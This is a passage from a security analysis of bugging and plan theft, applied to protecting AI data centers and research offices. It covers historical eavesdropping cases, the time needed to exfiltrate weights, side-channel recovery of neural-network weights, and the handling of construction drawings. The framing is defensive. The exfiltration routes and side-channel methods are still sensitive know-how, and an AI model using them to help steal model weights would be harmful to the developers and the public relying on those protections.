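American inspectors had a chance to find the bugs in 1978. They discovered an antenna in the embassy chimney but never worked out what it was for. A technician also X-rayed typewriters, but only the electrical parts where he expected a bug to draw power. In three of the four bugged typewriters then in the embassy, the bugs ran on batteries, so those parts were unaltered.

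According to Maneki, Soviet intelligence most likely installed the bugs while Soviet customs had the typewriters. Engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour per machine. There was no sign that any American had helped. The FBI tried to establish who had used each typewriter and what the Soviets might have read, but the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years. The last bugged machines had arrived in January 1984, a month before Reagan approved the search.

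The NSA took more care with the replacements. Its staff X-rayed and dismantled each machine to create a record for later comparison, then sealed it in a bag that they believed the Soviets could not copy. The staples on the wrapping had microscopic marks. In 1988 the State Department built a facility to inspect and pack this kind of equipment before sending it abroad.

Such precautions depend on recipients using them properly. An NSA chemist visiting a Navy ship in 1984 asked to see where the crew kept its cipher keys. The officer in charge had taken them all out of their tamper-proof canister, and he said the plastic bags the canister had come in were excellent for storing fish bait.

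### The African Union headquarters

China had almost every kind of access to the African Union's headquarters, a 20-story tower in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. The Chinese government paid for the $200 million complex, built it and supplied even the office furniture, according to The Strategist's *The African Union headquarters hack and Australia’s 5G network* (2018), an article from an Australian policy institute. China handed over the building in January 2012.

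On 26 January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde accused China of spying on the African Union's headquarters. According to De Tomas Colatin's *African Union headquarters hack (2018)*, staff had noticed an unusual surge of data leaving the building between midnight and 2 a.m. The servers had reportedly been sending it to Shanghai every night for five years. Officials discovered this in January 2017 and kept it to themselves for a year. DW's *China calls AU spying report 'preposterous'* (2018) adds that, in Le Monde's account, Ethiopian specialists then swept the building and removed microphones from desks and walls.

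Le Monde's sources were anonymous, and officials firmly denied its report. China's ambassador to the African Union called it preposterous, and Ethiopia's prime minister said there was nothing to spy on. Africanews (2018) reported that in February 2018 the head of the African Union Commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, called the allegations "totally false" while standing beside China's foreign minister in Beijing. He argued that China had no reason to spy on the union because it held no secret defense files.

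Faki's argument is weak, because the union coordinates the political and economic positions of dozens of governments, and any major power would like to know those positions in advance. He also had an obvious reason to avoid embarrassing the donor of his headquarters. Still, he was in a position to know what his staff had found, and the public has no published technical report against which to check the anonymous account.

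The data theft is better supported than the microphones. According to The Strategist, the Financial Times and other outlets confirmed the theft after Le Monde's story appeared. The union's conduct is also consistent with it. The union reportedly bought its own servers and declined a Chinese offer to configure them, and it later advertised for new firewalls. Organizations buy firewalls for many reasons, but declining free help from the country that built the building is stronger evidence. The microphone claim seems to rest on Le Monde's sources alone.

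Even if the data theft happened as described, it is hard to say who carried it out. The Chinese company Huawei signed a contract with the commission on 4 January 2012 and supplied the computing and storage for its data center. The Strategist's article, written to argue that Australia should be wary of Huawei, questions how the company could have missed a nightly theft for about 1,825 days. It does not allege complicity and allows for other explanations, including an insider, incompetence or servers outside Huawei's control.

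A later theft at the same site may have needed no help from the builders. In January 2020, after a tip from Japanese researchers, the union's technicians found that hackers had rigged servers in the basement of an annex to copy security camera footage from across the campus, including corridors and meeting rooms. The union had already replaced its servers by then. An internal memo blamed a Chinese hacking group known as Bronze President, according to a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2020). It is unclear whether the two thefts are connected, according to NATO CCDCOE's *African Union headquarters hack (2020)*.

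### Timor-Leste's cabinet offices

Renovation gives outsiders access to a building already in use, and the occupants usually welcome them. In 2004 Timor-Leste, a small, newly independent country north of Australia, was negotiating with Australia over oil and gas in the Timor Sea while Australia's aid program was paying for work on the Timorese cabinet offices in Dili, the capital. Bernard Collaery, a lawyer for Timor-Leste, later alleged that technicians from the Australian Secret Intelligence Service (ASIS) had used the work to "insert listening devices into the wall" (quoted in Devpolicy Blog's *‘Really disgraceful’*).

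The alleged target was a meeting room next to the prime minister's private office, where he met his negotiating team. According to a press report republished by Asia Pacific Solidarity Network, the building contract was useful because it gave access to the whole building, including the roof cavity. The work was big enough for its crane to cause traffic jams, so a few more technicians would hardly have stood out. None of this shows that the builders knew about an operation.

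According to The Independent's *Lawyer acting for East Timor is raided by Australian agents*, the eavesdroppers allegedly recorded ministers before and after each negotiating session and sent the transcripts to Australia by diplomatic bag. For this purpose, the devices needed to work only while the talks lasted. How long they stayed in the walls is not publicly known.

The allegation became public through a former ASIS technical director, who is said to have led the operation and was prepared to testify for Timor-Leste in an arbitration case in The Hague. Timor-Leste wanted to void the treaty that came out of the talks, which covered oil and gas worth about $40 billion. According to Rappler, a Timorese minister, Alfredo Pires, said his government had also identified the bugging team by checking flight and other records. In 2013 Australian security officers raided the homes of Collaery and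 the witness and stopped the witness from traveling to The Hague.

In 2018 Australia's conservative government approved the prosecution of both men for conspiring to reveal secret information. The former officer, known publicly as Witness K, pleaded guilty and received a suspended sentence in 2021, The Conversation reports. Collaery was due to stand trial in October 2022, but in July a new attorney general, Mark Dreyfus, ended the case, citing national security and Australia's relations with its neighbors, according to The Independent.

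The bugging allegation is very probably true, because the Australian government's conduct is hard to explain if Witness K invented the story. The government raided two homes, kept a witness out of an international hearing and spent years on prosecutions. However, Australia has never admitted the bugging, according to the Human Rights Law Centre, an advocacy group that opposed Collaery's prosecution, and no one appears to have shown a recovered device in public. Witness K's plea does not settle the matter, because his offense was conspiring to disclose information and no court had to rule on whether the operation took place.

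### The Chinese president's Boeing 767

Companies fit out a head of state's aircraft much as they fit out a building, installing walls, furniture and wiring in a finished shell. In January 2002 the Financial Times and the Washington Post reported that Chinese technicians had found more than 20 listening devices in a Boeing 767 meant for President Jiang Zemin. One was reportedly in the headboard of his bed. Contractors in San Antonio, Texas, had refitted the plane, and China had taken delivery only a few months earlier.

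Of these five cases, this one has the thinnest public evidence. Unnamed Chinese sources supplied the central claims, and the United States has not admitted planting anything. The Chinese government played the matter down, and President Bush visited Beijing the following month as planned. The refit gave American intelligence an opportunity to bug the plane, but that does not prove that it did so. People in China also had access to the plane after delivery, and some may have wanted to know what Jiang was saying.

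### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Routine inspection has a poor record in the cases where the public knows how the devices were found. The Great Seal passed an X-ray, and its bug was exposed only after an ambassador acted as bait. A 1978 inspection missed the bugs in the typewriters, and the NSA looked again only after another government's discovery. At the African Union, staff reportedly looked for microphones after noticing the network traffic. The bugging in Timor-Leste came to light because a man from the side responsible disclosed it.

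The list therefore overrepresents devices exposed by their own activity and operations that someone revealed. It also omits devices that victims found but never disclosed, and victims often have good reasons for silence. The US government kept GUNMAN secret until CBS News reported it in March 1985, eight months after the discovery, and the CIA's director was furious about the leak. African Union officials reportedly said nothing for a year.

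These five cases don't show how long a bug typically lasts. The longest-running bugs may still be in place, which would make the known cases look too short. But quick discoveries are probably missing too, because a bug that lasted eight years makes a better news story than one a guard found in its first week.

A foreign donor's involvement does not prove that a building has microphones in it. The Council on Foreign Relations lists parliament buildings that China has agreed to build in Zimbabwe, Congo, Malawi, Guinea-Bissau and Lesotho. China has also agreed to build a headquarters for ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, and to maintain it for three years. If no one reports a device in one of these buildings, it may contain none, or its owners may not have searched thoroughly.

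All five targets were governments or organizations of governments, so an AI company cannot use these cases to estimate how likely it is to be bugged. They are better evidence of how little access an intruder needs. The Soviets bugged Spaso House without touching its structure, and they bugged the embassy's typewriters before they reached the embassy. A company that guards its building site but accepts furniture and office equipment without checking them can be bugged in the same way.

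| Case | Access | How long | How it came to light | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Seal, Moscow | Gift to the ambassador | 1945 to 1952 | Security officer detected it while the ambassador dictated | Documented; US government recovered and displayed the device |
| Typewriters, Moscow and Leningrad | Probably Soviet customs, before delivery | About 1976 to 1984 | Another government's discovery, then X-rays | Documented; Americans recovered 16 bugs |
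| African Union headquarters, Addis Ababa | China built, furnished and equipped the building | 2012 to 2017, as alleged | Staff reportedly noticed nightly data transfers; a sweep followed | Alleged by unnamed officials; Financial Times confirmed the data theft but apparently not the microphones; China and the African Union deny it |
| Cabinet offices, Dili | Renovation paid for by Australian aid | During the 2004 talks; full length unknown | Former intelligence officer came forward | Alleged in detail by an insider; Australia has not admitted it but prosecuted those who disclosed it |
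| Chinese president's Boeing 767 | Refit by contractors in Texas | A few months at most after delivery | Chinese technicians reportedly found the devices | Alleged in press reports from unnamed sources; no US admission |

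## What a hidden device could collect from an AI facility

Any hidden device needs a source of information, power, a way to send or store what it collects, and enough time to work before someone finds it. The Great Seal bug had all four, drawing its power from a radio beam sent from outside. Defenders can largely solve the problem by reliably denying an attacker any one of them.

The four needs also conflict. A transmitter that sends more data uses more power and is easier to detect. A device that only stores data emits less signal, but someone has to return to retrieve it. Access during construction helps an attacker most with power and time, because a device can draw on building wiring, which doesn't run down like a battery, and stay hidden behind a finished wall, which few owners open without a reason.

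### An office, a control room and a data hall

A research office is the best place for a microphone or camera, because people talk about their work there and leave it on display. Power outlets are plentiful, phones, laptops and meeting-room equipment already emit radio signals, and years may pass before anyone takes the furniture apart. Speech also needs little storage. At about 16 kbit/s, 2,000 working hours take up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

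A device hidden in a control room would probably collect more valuable information from the screens than from conversations. The screens would help someone plan a break-in or sabotage but reveal little about how a model works. Staff are often in these rooms day and night, so an intruder would find it hard to return to retrieve a recorder.

Power readings could also reveal something about the computing. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), a study for electrical system planners, models AI chips as they switch between heavy work on a user's prompt, lighter work on the answer, and idling. It adds up the power use of individual servers to estimate how power use varies over time for racks, rows and whole facilities, with a median energy error below 5 percent in most configurations. The study predicts power from workload, whereas an eavesdropper would have to infer workload from power, which is harder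 when a reading combines thousands of machines. Still, a device in the power supply could probably show when a large job starts, stops or fails.

The data hall holds the weights, but a microphone there would pick up mostly fan noise. To collect the weights, a device would have to reach the data itself, which may be encrypted. Thiergart and colleagues want data to stay encrypted until it is inside the AI chip, so that someone who taps a cable between machines gets nothing readable. They add that current commercial chips fall short of this, and that the manufacturers do not claim to protect against physical attacks. A device in a data hall would have plenty of power available, but it may not stay hidden for long, because technicians open racks to replace failed parts and might notice it.

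The data then has to get out of the facility. IAPS describes three routes for stolen weights: the main network, the separate management network that staff use to control the machines, and covert channels. The owner can monitor both networks. Covert channels avoid that monitoring but are usually much slower.

### How long the data would take to leave

Transfer time is the number of bits divided by the number sent per second. One terabyte of weights, a plausible size for a large model, is 8 trillion bits. In the table, 16 kbit/s is a speech channel, 1 Mbit/s would carry low-quality video, and 1 Gbit/s is a fast network connection.

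| What leaves | Size in bits | At 16 kbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | 0.016 seconds | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond |
| Research idea, written in 500 words | About 24,000 | 1.5 seconds | 0.02 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| One hour of speech | 58 million | 1 hour | 58 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 100 megabytes of weights | 800 million | 14 hours | 13 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
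| 1 terabyte of weights | 8 trillion | 16 years | 93 days | 2.2 hours |

Real transfers would take longer, because these figures assume a transmitter that sends continuously and never has to resend data. A 1 Mbit/s transmitter that sent in short bursts, as the Soviet typewriter bugs did, and was on 1 percent of the time would need about 25 years to send the terabyte. A thief could compress the weights, but storing each one in 4 bits instead of 16 would only cut the 16 years to four.

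Stolen weights also lose value during a slow transfer. The RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that trend somehow lasted through a 16-year transfer, matching the stolen model would take less than a ten-millionth of the original computing power by the time the last bit arrived. Over a 93-day transfer at 1 Mbit/s, the requirement would fall by only about 23 percent, so the weights would still be worth stealing.

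The terabyte is about 31 billion times larger than the key. Even a faint signal carrying one bit per second would transmit the key in under five minutes. For a small device working alone, conversations, passwords, keys and research ideas are therefore much more plausible targets than a full copy of the weights.

### What an overheard idea is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These insights may concern training a model, improving it after training, or running it more cheaply. Their study drew on 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Participants said some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The study's example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind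 today's language models.

The study found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. Someone listening to a meeting could learn a tuning trick that a researcher explains in a few sentences, but couldn't steal a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. An insight is also harder to protect when more people need to know it, because each of them may talk about it in another room.

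Stolen weights are useful immediately, while a stolen insight may improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has enough chips, data and engineers. The study gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole the method before it was published could have made every language model they trained much more useful. For a state with its own AI industry, a few insights like that might be worth more than one company's weights. A criminal gang would probably prefer the weights, or would have to find a buyer for the insight.

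A hidden microphone picks up what careful employees say only to each other, and it keeps working after a talkative employee leaves. But there are easier ways to steal ideas, such as getting an engineer to talk over dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain insights, and their participants rated human spying and careless staff as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level, from amateurs to leading states.

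A company may therefore need to protect its offices as carefully as its data halls. The RAND study allows different levels of protection if a company thinks attackers are more interested in its weights than its ideas. Similarly, Thiergart and colleagues base the choice of ICD 705 rules partly on whether the company also wants to prevent theft of its research ideas. But they insist that remote offices connected to the protected network meet the same standard as the data centers. A company that followed this advice could not use an ordinary contractor for those offices.

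### When the weights would be at risk after all

The argument that a hidden device is more likely to steal ideas and keys than model weights assumes that the device is small, slow and working alone. It fails if the device gives the attacker a faster way in. A stolen password or key could let hackers into the company's network, where they could copy the weights over the company's own lines. This is probably the most important exception, because the device would need to send only a few hundred bits for the attacker to get the whole model.

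A device with its own fast connection would be another exception, since at 1 Gbit/s it could send the terabyte in an afternoon. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights, to keep the weights inside even if other defenses fail. A network limit would not slow a transmitter that bypasses the network, which is one reason for shielding.

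An attacker with an accomplice on site might not need a transmitter, because a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a stick of gum. The accomplice would still have to get the model's weights in readable form and carry the drive out.

Finally, the attacker may not need the whole model. Many companies adapt a freely available model with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of weights. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker would then need to steal only those weights. If they came to 100 megabytes, the attacker could send them out through a speech channel overnight. This matters less to frontier developers, who train their own models from scratch.

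### Reading a model from its emissions

A device in a data hall might not need to tap a cable if it could work out a model's weights from the signals that chips give off, which is called a side-channel attack. A neural network repeatedly multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. In the usual method, an attacker who knows the input tries each possible weight and predicts how many bits in the chip would flip as the total changes. The attacker then compares each prediction with many recordings, called traces, of the chip's power draw or electromagnetic field. The weight whose predictions best match the traces is probably the right one, and the attacker repeats the process for the next weight.

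Researchers have recovered neural network weights from small computers by holding a probe very close to the chip. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes the BarraCUDA attack on the NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer used in robots and smart cameras. The researchers recorded about 15 million traces over ten days, and they knew the network's architecture and could choose its inputs. Horvath and colleagues later attacked a two-layer network on a newer Jetson and recovered all 288 weights in its first layer, typically with a few hundred thousand traces or fewer.

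Horvath and colleagues also tried the attack from a distance, with the antenna 100 centimeters from the target and behind glass. The target was an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They assumed they already knew the first seven weights in a sequence and looked for the eighth among 5,106 possible values. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first in one part of the model, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. They had found a real signal, but three partly successful guesses fall far short of recovering a billion weights. They say the distant attack is not yet practical.

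An attacker can learn a model's architecture more easily and from farther away. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, tested five consumer graphics cards and identified layers with 97.6 percent accuracy and their settings with 94.0 percent. On one card, accuracy for layers was about 87 percent at five meters and 42 percent at seven. A concrete wall made little difference. A busy Wi-Fi router one meter from the computer lowered accuracy by nearly nine percentage points. When the researchers trained their software on one generation of cards and tested it on another, accuracy averaged only about 70 percent. They leave to future work models spread across several chips, which is how frontier models always run.

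Of these experiments, only the one in *Energon* (2025) used a data-center chip, an NVIDIA A40. *Energon* recorded the chip's power draw and found clearly different patterns for transformers of different sizes, which could help an attacker identify the model. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) recovered users' prompts and the model's answers from a one-billion-weight Llama model running on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a credit card.

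Better antennas and longer recording would probably not be enough to extend these attacks to a frontier model. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements. The attacker needed fewer than ten traces to recover a key for AES, a standard encryption method. Making a working copy of an eight-layer image network took 5,000 traces, and an 11-layer one took 20,000. For a 21-layer network, even 200,000 were not enough. The number of traces needed grew exponentially with the number of layers, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers.

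Rounding makes it harder for an attacker to recover a neural network's exact weights. Networks often use 16-bit numbers, and in one common format, the next number after 8 is 8.0078125. If a weight adds only 0.003 to a running total of 8, the chip rounds the result back to 8. Many different weights therefore produce the same total, and the attacker can't tell which one is right. Networks also discard detail as data passes through them, which leaves an attacker less variation to work with in the deeper layers.

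Noise greatly reduces how many of a model's weights an attacker can recover. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise in the BarraCUDA measurements and added the same amount to their simulation. With more than 12 million traces, they recovered only 34 percent of the weights in the first layer of a trained network and less than 2 percent in the second.

A thief may settle for an approximate copy of a model, which takes far fewer traces than recovering the exact weights. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a security researcher at Binghamton University, argues in Computer Architecture Today that attackers need only a model that behaves like the original. They could build one by combining partial information about the weights with ordinary training, though this may require some of the original training data. But he writes that no existing side channel can reliably recover the weights of models as large as today's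 language models.

For a data center, the AES result may be more worrying than any of the neural network results, because it suggests that an eavesdropper would have a much better chance of reading the key that protects the weights than the weights themselves. A real server is far noisier than the simulation, so the attacker would need many more than ten traces.

These findings all come from published academic research, mostly on cheap hardware. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, and notes that its secret designs make it hard for outsiders to study. An intelligence agency could buy the same chips and work on them for years, so its equipment may well have a longer range than anything in these papers. Still, it seems very unlikely that anyone can now reconstruct a frontier model from emissions alone when thousands of chips in a hall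 are each running part of it.

### The public record of devices in data centers

Public silence from AI companies would be weak evidence that data centers are rarely bugged. According to IAPS, most of these companies do not have to report security incidents. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. A company that found a hidden transmitter would have more reason to keep quiet, since the news could alarm customers and investors. Intelligence agencies might also ask for secrecy while they studied the device.

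Many of the largest AI data centers are also only a few years old, so a bug that stayed hidden as long as the ones in the typewriters would not have been found yet. Even if someone found an undocumented communication part in power equipment, it might be the manufacturer's own maintenance link rather than a bug.

IAPS recommends that the US government extend its planned cyber incident reporting rules to cover AI data centers. Reports of hidden devices would be more useful if companies also had to disclose how thoroughly they had searched.

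## Controlling drawings and design files

A hidden device is useful only in the right place, and drawings show an intruder where that is. The best-known losses of plans involved two intelligence headquarters, in Canberra and Berlin. No public evidence links either loss to a later bug or break-in.

### What the drawings give away

Cable routes show where data and power pass through corridors and ceilings that guards watch less closely than the data halls. Alarm drawings show where the sensors are and which areas they don't cover. A wall build-up lists the layers of a wall, from which an eavesdropper can work out how much sound gets through and how much space there is behind the surface. Plant-room layouts show which chillers, pumps and batteries serve which halls.

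Electrical engineers also draw the whole power system on one sheet, called a single-line diagram. It may be more useful to a saboteur than the rest of the drawing set, because anyone who can read it can look for single points of failure, meaning equipment whose loss stops everything that depends on it.

Paper drawings scatter this information over hundreds of sheets. Many large projects now use building information modelling, or BIM, in which the firms share a digital model of the building. Each wall, pipe and cable tray in the model can carry data such as its maker, rating and the equipment it serves. Architects, engineers and subcontractors add their own parts and check them against everyone else's to catch conflicts, such as a duct that runs through a beam. Someone who steals the combined model may be able to use the software to list the rooms that depend on a particular switchboard.

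The number of copies grows with the number of firms. The new Berlin headquarters of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had well over 16,000 construction drawings, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Kosten für den Neubau der Zentrale des Bundesnachrichtendienstes in Berlin* (2012), a written government answer to members of parliament. At that time, 180 main contractors and 1,120 subcontractors had access to the site. If each of those 1,300 firms had kept only 50 drawings, there would have been 65,000 copies outside the owner's offices, not counting forwarded emails and laptop backups.

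### Canberra, 2013

In May 2013 Four Corners, an Australian television program, reported that hackers had stolen plans for the new headquarters of ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence service, allegedly by breaking into a contractor's computers. Technology Decisions' *ASIO blueprints stolen by Chinese hackers* (2013) says the stolen material reportedly included floor plans, communications cabling, server locations and details of the security systems. An expert from the Australian National University, quoted by DW, said that someone with the building plans could start to construct wiring diagrams. According to iTnews' *Chinese hackers steal ASIO blueprints, Defence docs*, the program's most alarming claim was that ASIO had to either gut and redesign the building or work there with heightened caution.

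The government would not publicly confirm or deny the theft. Nextgov's *Australia* (2013) reported that officials were confirming the breach, while Technology Decisions reported that national security officials denied it. After a confidential briefing with ASIO, George Brandis, a senior opposition politician, called the affair "a very serious matter" that ASIO had dealt with. He had a political motive to make it sound serious, but he is unlikely to have said that ASIO had dealt with something that never happened, so a theft of some kind seems likely.

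The evidence about who did it is much weaker. Four Corners traced the plans to a server in China, but attackers often work through other people's computers, and China's foreign ministry said there was no way to be so certain.

The cost is also unknown. The Australian newspaper reported that the theft was at least three years old and that ASIO's operations were no longer at risk. If that is right, ASIO may have had time to change cable routes or security systems before builders installed them, which would have been far cheaper than gutting a finished building.

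According to the official answer to a senator's question, in the Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs' *Question No. SBE14/200*, spending had reached A$666.5 million by the end of November 2014. The senator gave the original 2008 budget as A$606 million. Four Corners had named the theft as one reason for the delay, but the answer denied that anything in the program had affected the schedule. It attributed the delays to the collapse of a major subcontractor and faults found during testing. The denial covers only the schedule, so ASIO may still have paid for changes it has never disclosed.

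### Berlin, 2011

The German magazine Focus reported in July 2011 that plans of the BND's unfinished headquarters had gone missing, possibly a year earlier. PRI (2011) relayed press claims that the plans showed alarms, emergency exits, wall thicknesses and locks. The BND's president, Ernst Uhrlau, said they covered only a car park, the energy supply and a canteen. Within a week, Focus and Der Spiegel were reporting that the plans showed laboratories, offices and security entrances, according to The Local's *Stolen intelligence HQ plans threaten position of top spook* (2011).

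The government published its findings six months later, and they fell between the two accounts. The excerpts in Focus came from three detailed drawings of the lowest story of the northern section. They showed technical rooms, archives and offices, so Uhrlau's first description was too narrow. The drawings also showed wall thicknesses, cable shafts, security airlocks and soundproofing. All three had the lowest German security marking, roughly equivalent to "for official use only." The investigators said there was no conclusive proof that anyone had seen drawings with a higher marking, which is weaker than saying no one had.

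The investigators never found out how the drawings reached the magazine Focus. Building firms could copy drawings with this marking without keeping a record, and could work on them away from the site. The government pointed out that nobody needed to smuggle or steal them. *Security breach* (Kimball, 2011) reports that one firm had made several hundred copies for site managers and subcontractors. Focus described company stamps on the plans, which suggested that it had a contractor's working copy, but the investigators could not identify the copy without seeing it.

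All this happened despite tight physical security at the site, which did not protect a drawing in an office across town. The National reported that more than 100 cameras monitored the workers and that every worker had passed checks before entering.

The government concluded that it did not need to redesign anything. Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht über die Tätigkeit des Vertrauensgremiums* (2012), a parliamentary committee's report, dates the approval of an extra €25 million for the project's security to April 2010, more than a year before Focus published its story, so the leak did not prompt it. The same report gives an expected added cost of at least €10 million for botched ventilation work. In both Canberra and Berlin, trouble with air-conditioning contractors had a better-documented effect on costs than the lost plans did. However, intelligence agencies have good reason to play down such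 a loss, and neither government published a full damage assessment.

### Sorting and splitting the files

The main international standard for controlling drawings and design files is ISO 19650-5, published in 2020. It covers sensitive information in digital building models and in any other project, throughout the life of the asset (ISO, 2020). It replaced a British specification from 2015. A review confirmed the standard in February 2026 (iTeh Standards, *ISO 19650-5:2020*, 2020).

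The standard requires the owner's top management to start the process. According to BIMplus, it begins with a "security triage" to decide whether the project needs special protection and record the reasons. If protection is needed, the team assesses the risks to each piece of sensitive information. Piazzi says the practical questions are who needs access, for how long, and what they should do with the information afterwards. In 2020, CPNI, NPSA's predecessor, issued British guidance on the triage and on sharing information carefully.

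The British specification required a named security manager for the building. The ISO standard dropped that as a specific role, according to the Centre for Digital Built Britain (2020). An AI developer should probably appoint one anyway, because when hundreds of firms work on a project, each can assume that someone else is keeping track of the files.

The Tech Spec, the US rulebook for SCIFs, requires everyone to handle construction plans and related documents as the construction security plan directs. The accrediting official decides who may see the alarm system's technical drawings, installation instructions and specifications. US threat ratings for particular places are classified, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that a planning document linking a rating to a SCIF's location normally carries the same classification. Adding a note that explains why the walls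 are so thick might therefore make a harmless drawing sensitive.

An AI developer has no power to classify documents in the legal sense, but it could sort its files in a similar way:

| File | Who needs it | Sensible handling |
|---|---|---|
| Site plan, outside views, grid connection | Planners, utilities, neighbors | Assume it will become public |
| Structural drawings and general floor plans | Most trades | Project firms only; neutral room names |
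| Single-line diagrams, cooling layouts, cable routes | The trades and engineers doing that work | Named people, with a record of each copy |
| Alarm, camera, lock and shielding details | Security installers and security staff | A few named people; no copies off site |
| Threat assessments for the site | Security staff and senior managers | Keep out of the shared model |

The sorting only works if the shared model follows it. The Centre for Digital Built Britain insists that the standard should not undermine collaboration, but security and collaboration do conflict. A cooling engineer who can't see the cable trays may run a pipe through them. One answer is to give each trade its own part in full and show the rest as plain shapes, without labels, ratings or connections, so the engineer can see that a space is occupied but not what is in it.

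Neutral room names, like those on the Soviets' Washington drawings, take very little effort. The German government said the BND's drawings gave only general purposes, from which a reader could not usually infer a room's exact function. Such labels work less well in a data center, where an engineer can tell which rooms hold the chips from the size of a power feed or cooling pipe.

### Copies, contractors and handover

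Access logs record who opened a file and when, and a visible or hidden mark can tie each copy to one recipient. If every firm on the BND project had received individually marked drawings, investigators would have had a better chance of tracing the leak, provided a mark had survived in the published excerpts. A thief can still crop a drawing, redraw it or photograph a screen. Mapmakers have sometimes caught copyists by planting small deliberate errors, but this is risky in construction drawings because a builder might follow the error.

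Contractors' own computers are harder to secure, and intruders reportedly got in through them at Canberra. A company can require its contractors to use strong passwords, encryption and prompt updates, but it can't realistically audit a thousand small firms. It is more practical to keep the sensitive files on the owner's system and let contractors view them there, without downloading. Crews on site still need a managed tablet, for example, or numbered prints that they return at the end of the shift. This is slower, and a foreman under time pressure will be tempted to photograph the drawings.

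The owner also has to stop people from changing the files. Construction Management notes that protection against modification is one of the standard's aims. Someone who adds a cable duct to the model could get honest workers to build it. The owner should keep an approved version that contractors cannot edit, and compare new versions with it before work starts.

These measures limit how much a trusted person can collect, but they do not stop that person from leaking the drawings they need for the job. Some investigators suspected the Soviet émigré on the Moscow embassy's design team of doing this.

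At handover, the owner should close accounts, collect the prints and ask each firm to return or destroy its files. The BND project had a rule like this, but according to The National, Focus reported that one copy of the plans never came back. The investigators accounted for the copies that the BND and the federal property agency had received, but could not tell whether anyone had duplicated them. A certificate of destruction therefore cannot prove that no copies remain. Many firms have legitimate reasons to keep some records, such as for a warranty claim or a lawsuit, so the contract should specify what they may keep and for how long.

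The owner must keep its own set of drawings and design files for any later search of the building. Under the Tech Spec, the SCIF's security officer keeps the alarm system's design and installation documents after the facility opens.

Some copies of the plans will probably leak, so the building should stay secure even if an intruder has one. The German government made this argument about the BND headquarters, where each security zone had its own access rules and technical protection. An owner can also change camera positions, locks and room assignments late in the project, after most contractors have left. Moving a cable shaft or a main switchboard is far more expensive, so they need protection that doesn't depend on keeping their location secret.

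### What an AI campus cannot hide

Public records describe the outside of an AI campus in some detail. Planning files show the footprint and the roads. Environmental reviews and permits may cover water, noise, and the number and size of generators. Utility filings can show how much power a site will need and when, which lets an outsider roughly estimate the number of chips. At an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 300 megawatts would run about 200,000 chips. Satellite images show how far construction of the halls, substations and cooling equipment has progressed.

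Aerial photographs can also reveal details that are missing from the paperwork. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial images showing 35 gas turbines at xAI's data center in Memphis, while the company was seeking a permit for 15. The difference mattered to neighbors who were worried about air pollution.

Developers often ask local officials to sign secrecy agreements while they are negotiating a project. They have some good reasons. Landowners raise their prices when they hear that a rich company is buying, and competitors can learn about a company's plans from its power requests. A detailed layout also helps an attacker. Residents and reporters object that they cannot judge a project's effect on their electricity bills, water and air if officials have promised not to discuss it.

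This conflict helped defeat Project Blue, a large data center proposed near Tucson, Arizona. Local officials had signed secrecy agreements that kept them from naming the intended user, but reporters found Amazon Web Services named in county records. In August 2025, after weeks of protest over water, power and secrecy, the city council voted unanimously against the project.

The security case for hiding a campus's location, size or owner is weak. A foreign state can photograph the site from orbit, and thousands of construction workers will know where it is. Secrecy may delay discovery by some months, which is useful for buying land but does little against a patient spy. There is a much stronger case for withholding alarm drawings, internal cable routes, single-line diagrams and the location of research offices inside a building. Residents rarely need these details to judge a project's effects,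 so the public planning file can omit them.

Some files that regulators need could also help an attacker. For example, a regulator may need a map of every generator's exact position to model air pollution. The developer could file that map confidentially and publish the number of generators, their total emissions and the expected effect on air quality at the nearest homes.

Germany used a similar arrangement for the BND headquarters. A committee of ten members of parliament, all bound to secrecy, received reports every six months, visited the site and published the main costs. Even so, the government disclosed in a public answer that 60 BND employees were guarding the construction site and that 20 employees of a private firm controlled access and keys. A county could likewise appoint an independent engineer to read a developer's confidential drawings and publish the findings on water, noise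 and power. Residents would have to trust the engineer, so the county, not the developer, should choose the engineer.

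## Construction security rules for classified facilities

A US agency that wants a SCIF must plan how to secure its construction before hiring a builder. An accrediting official approves the plan and later decides whether anyone may use the finished rooms. An AI company could copy most of this system from public documents, but it would have to appoint its own official with the power to refuse to open the building.

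### The directive, the standards and the Tech Spec

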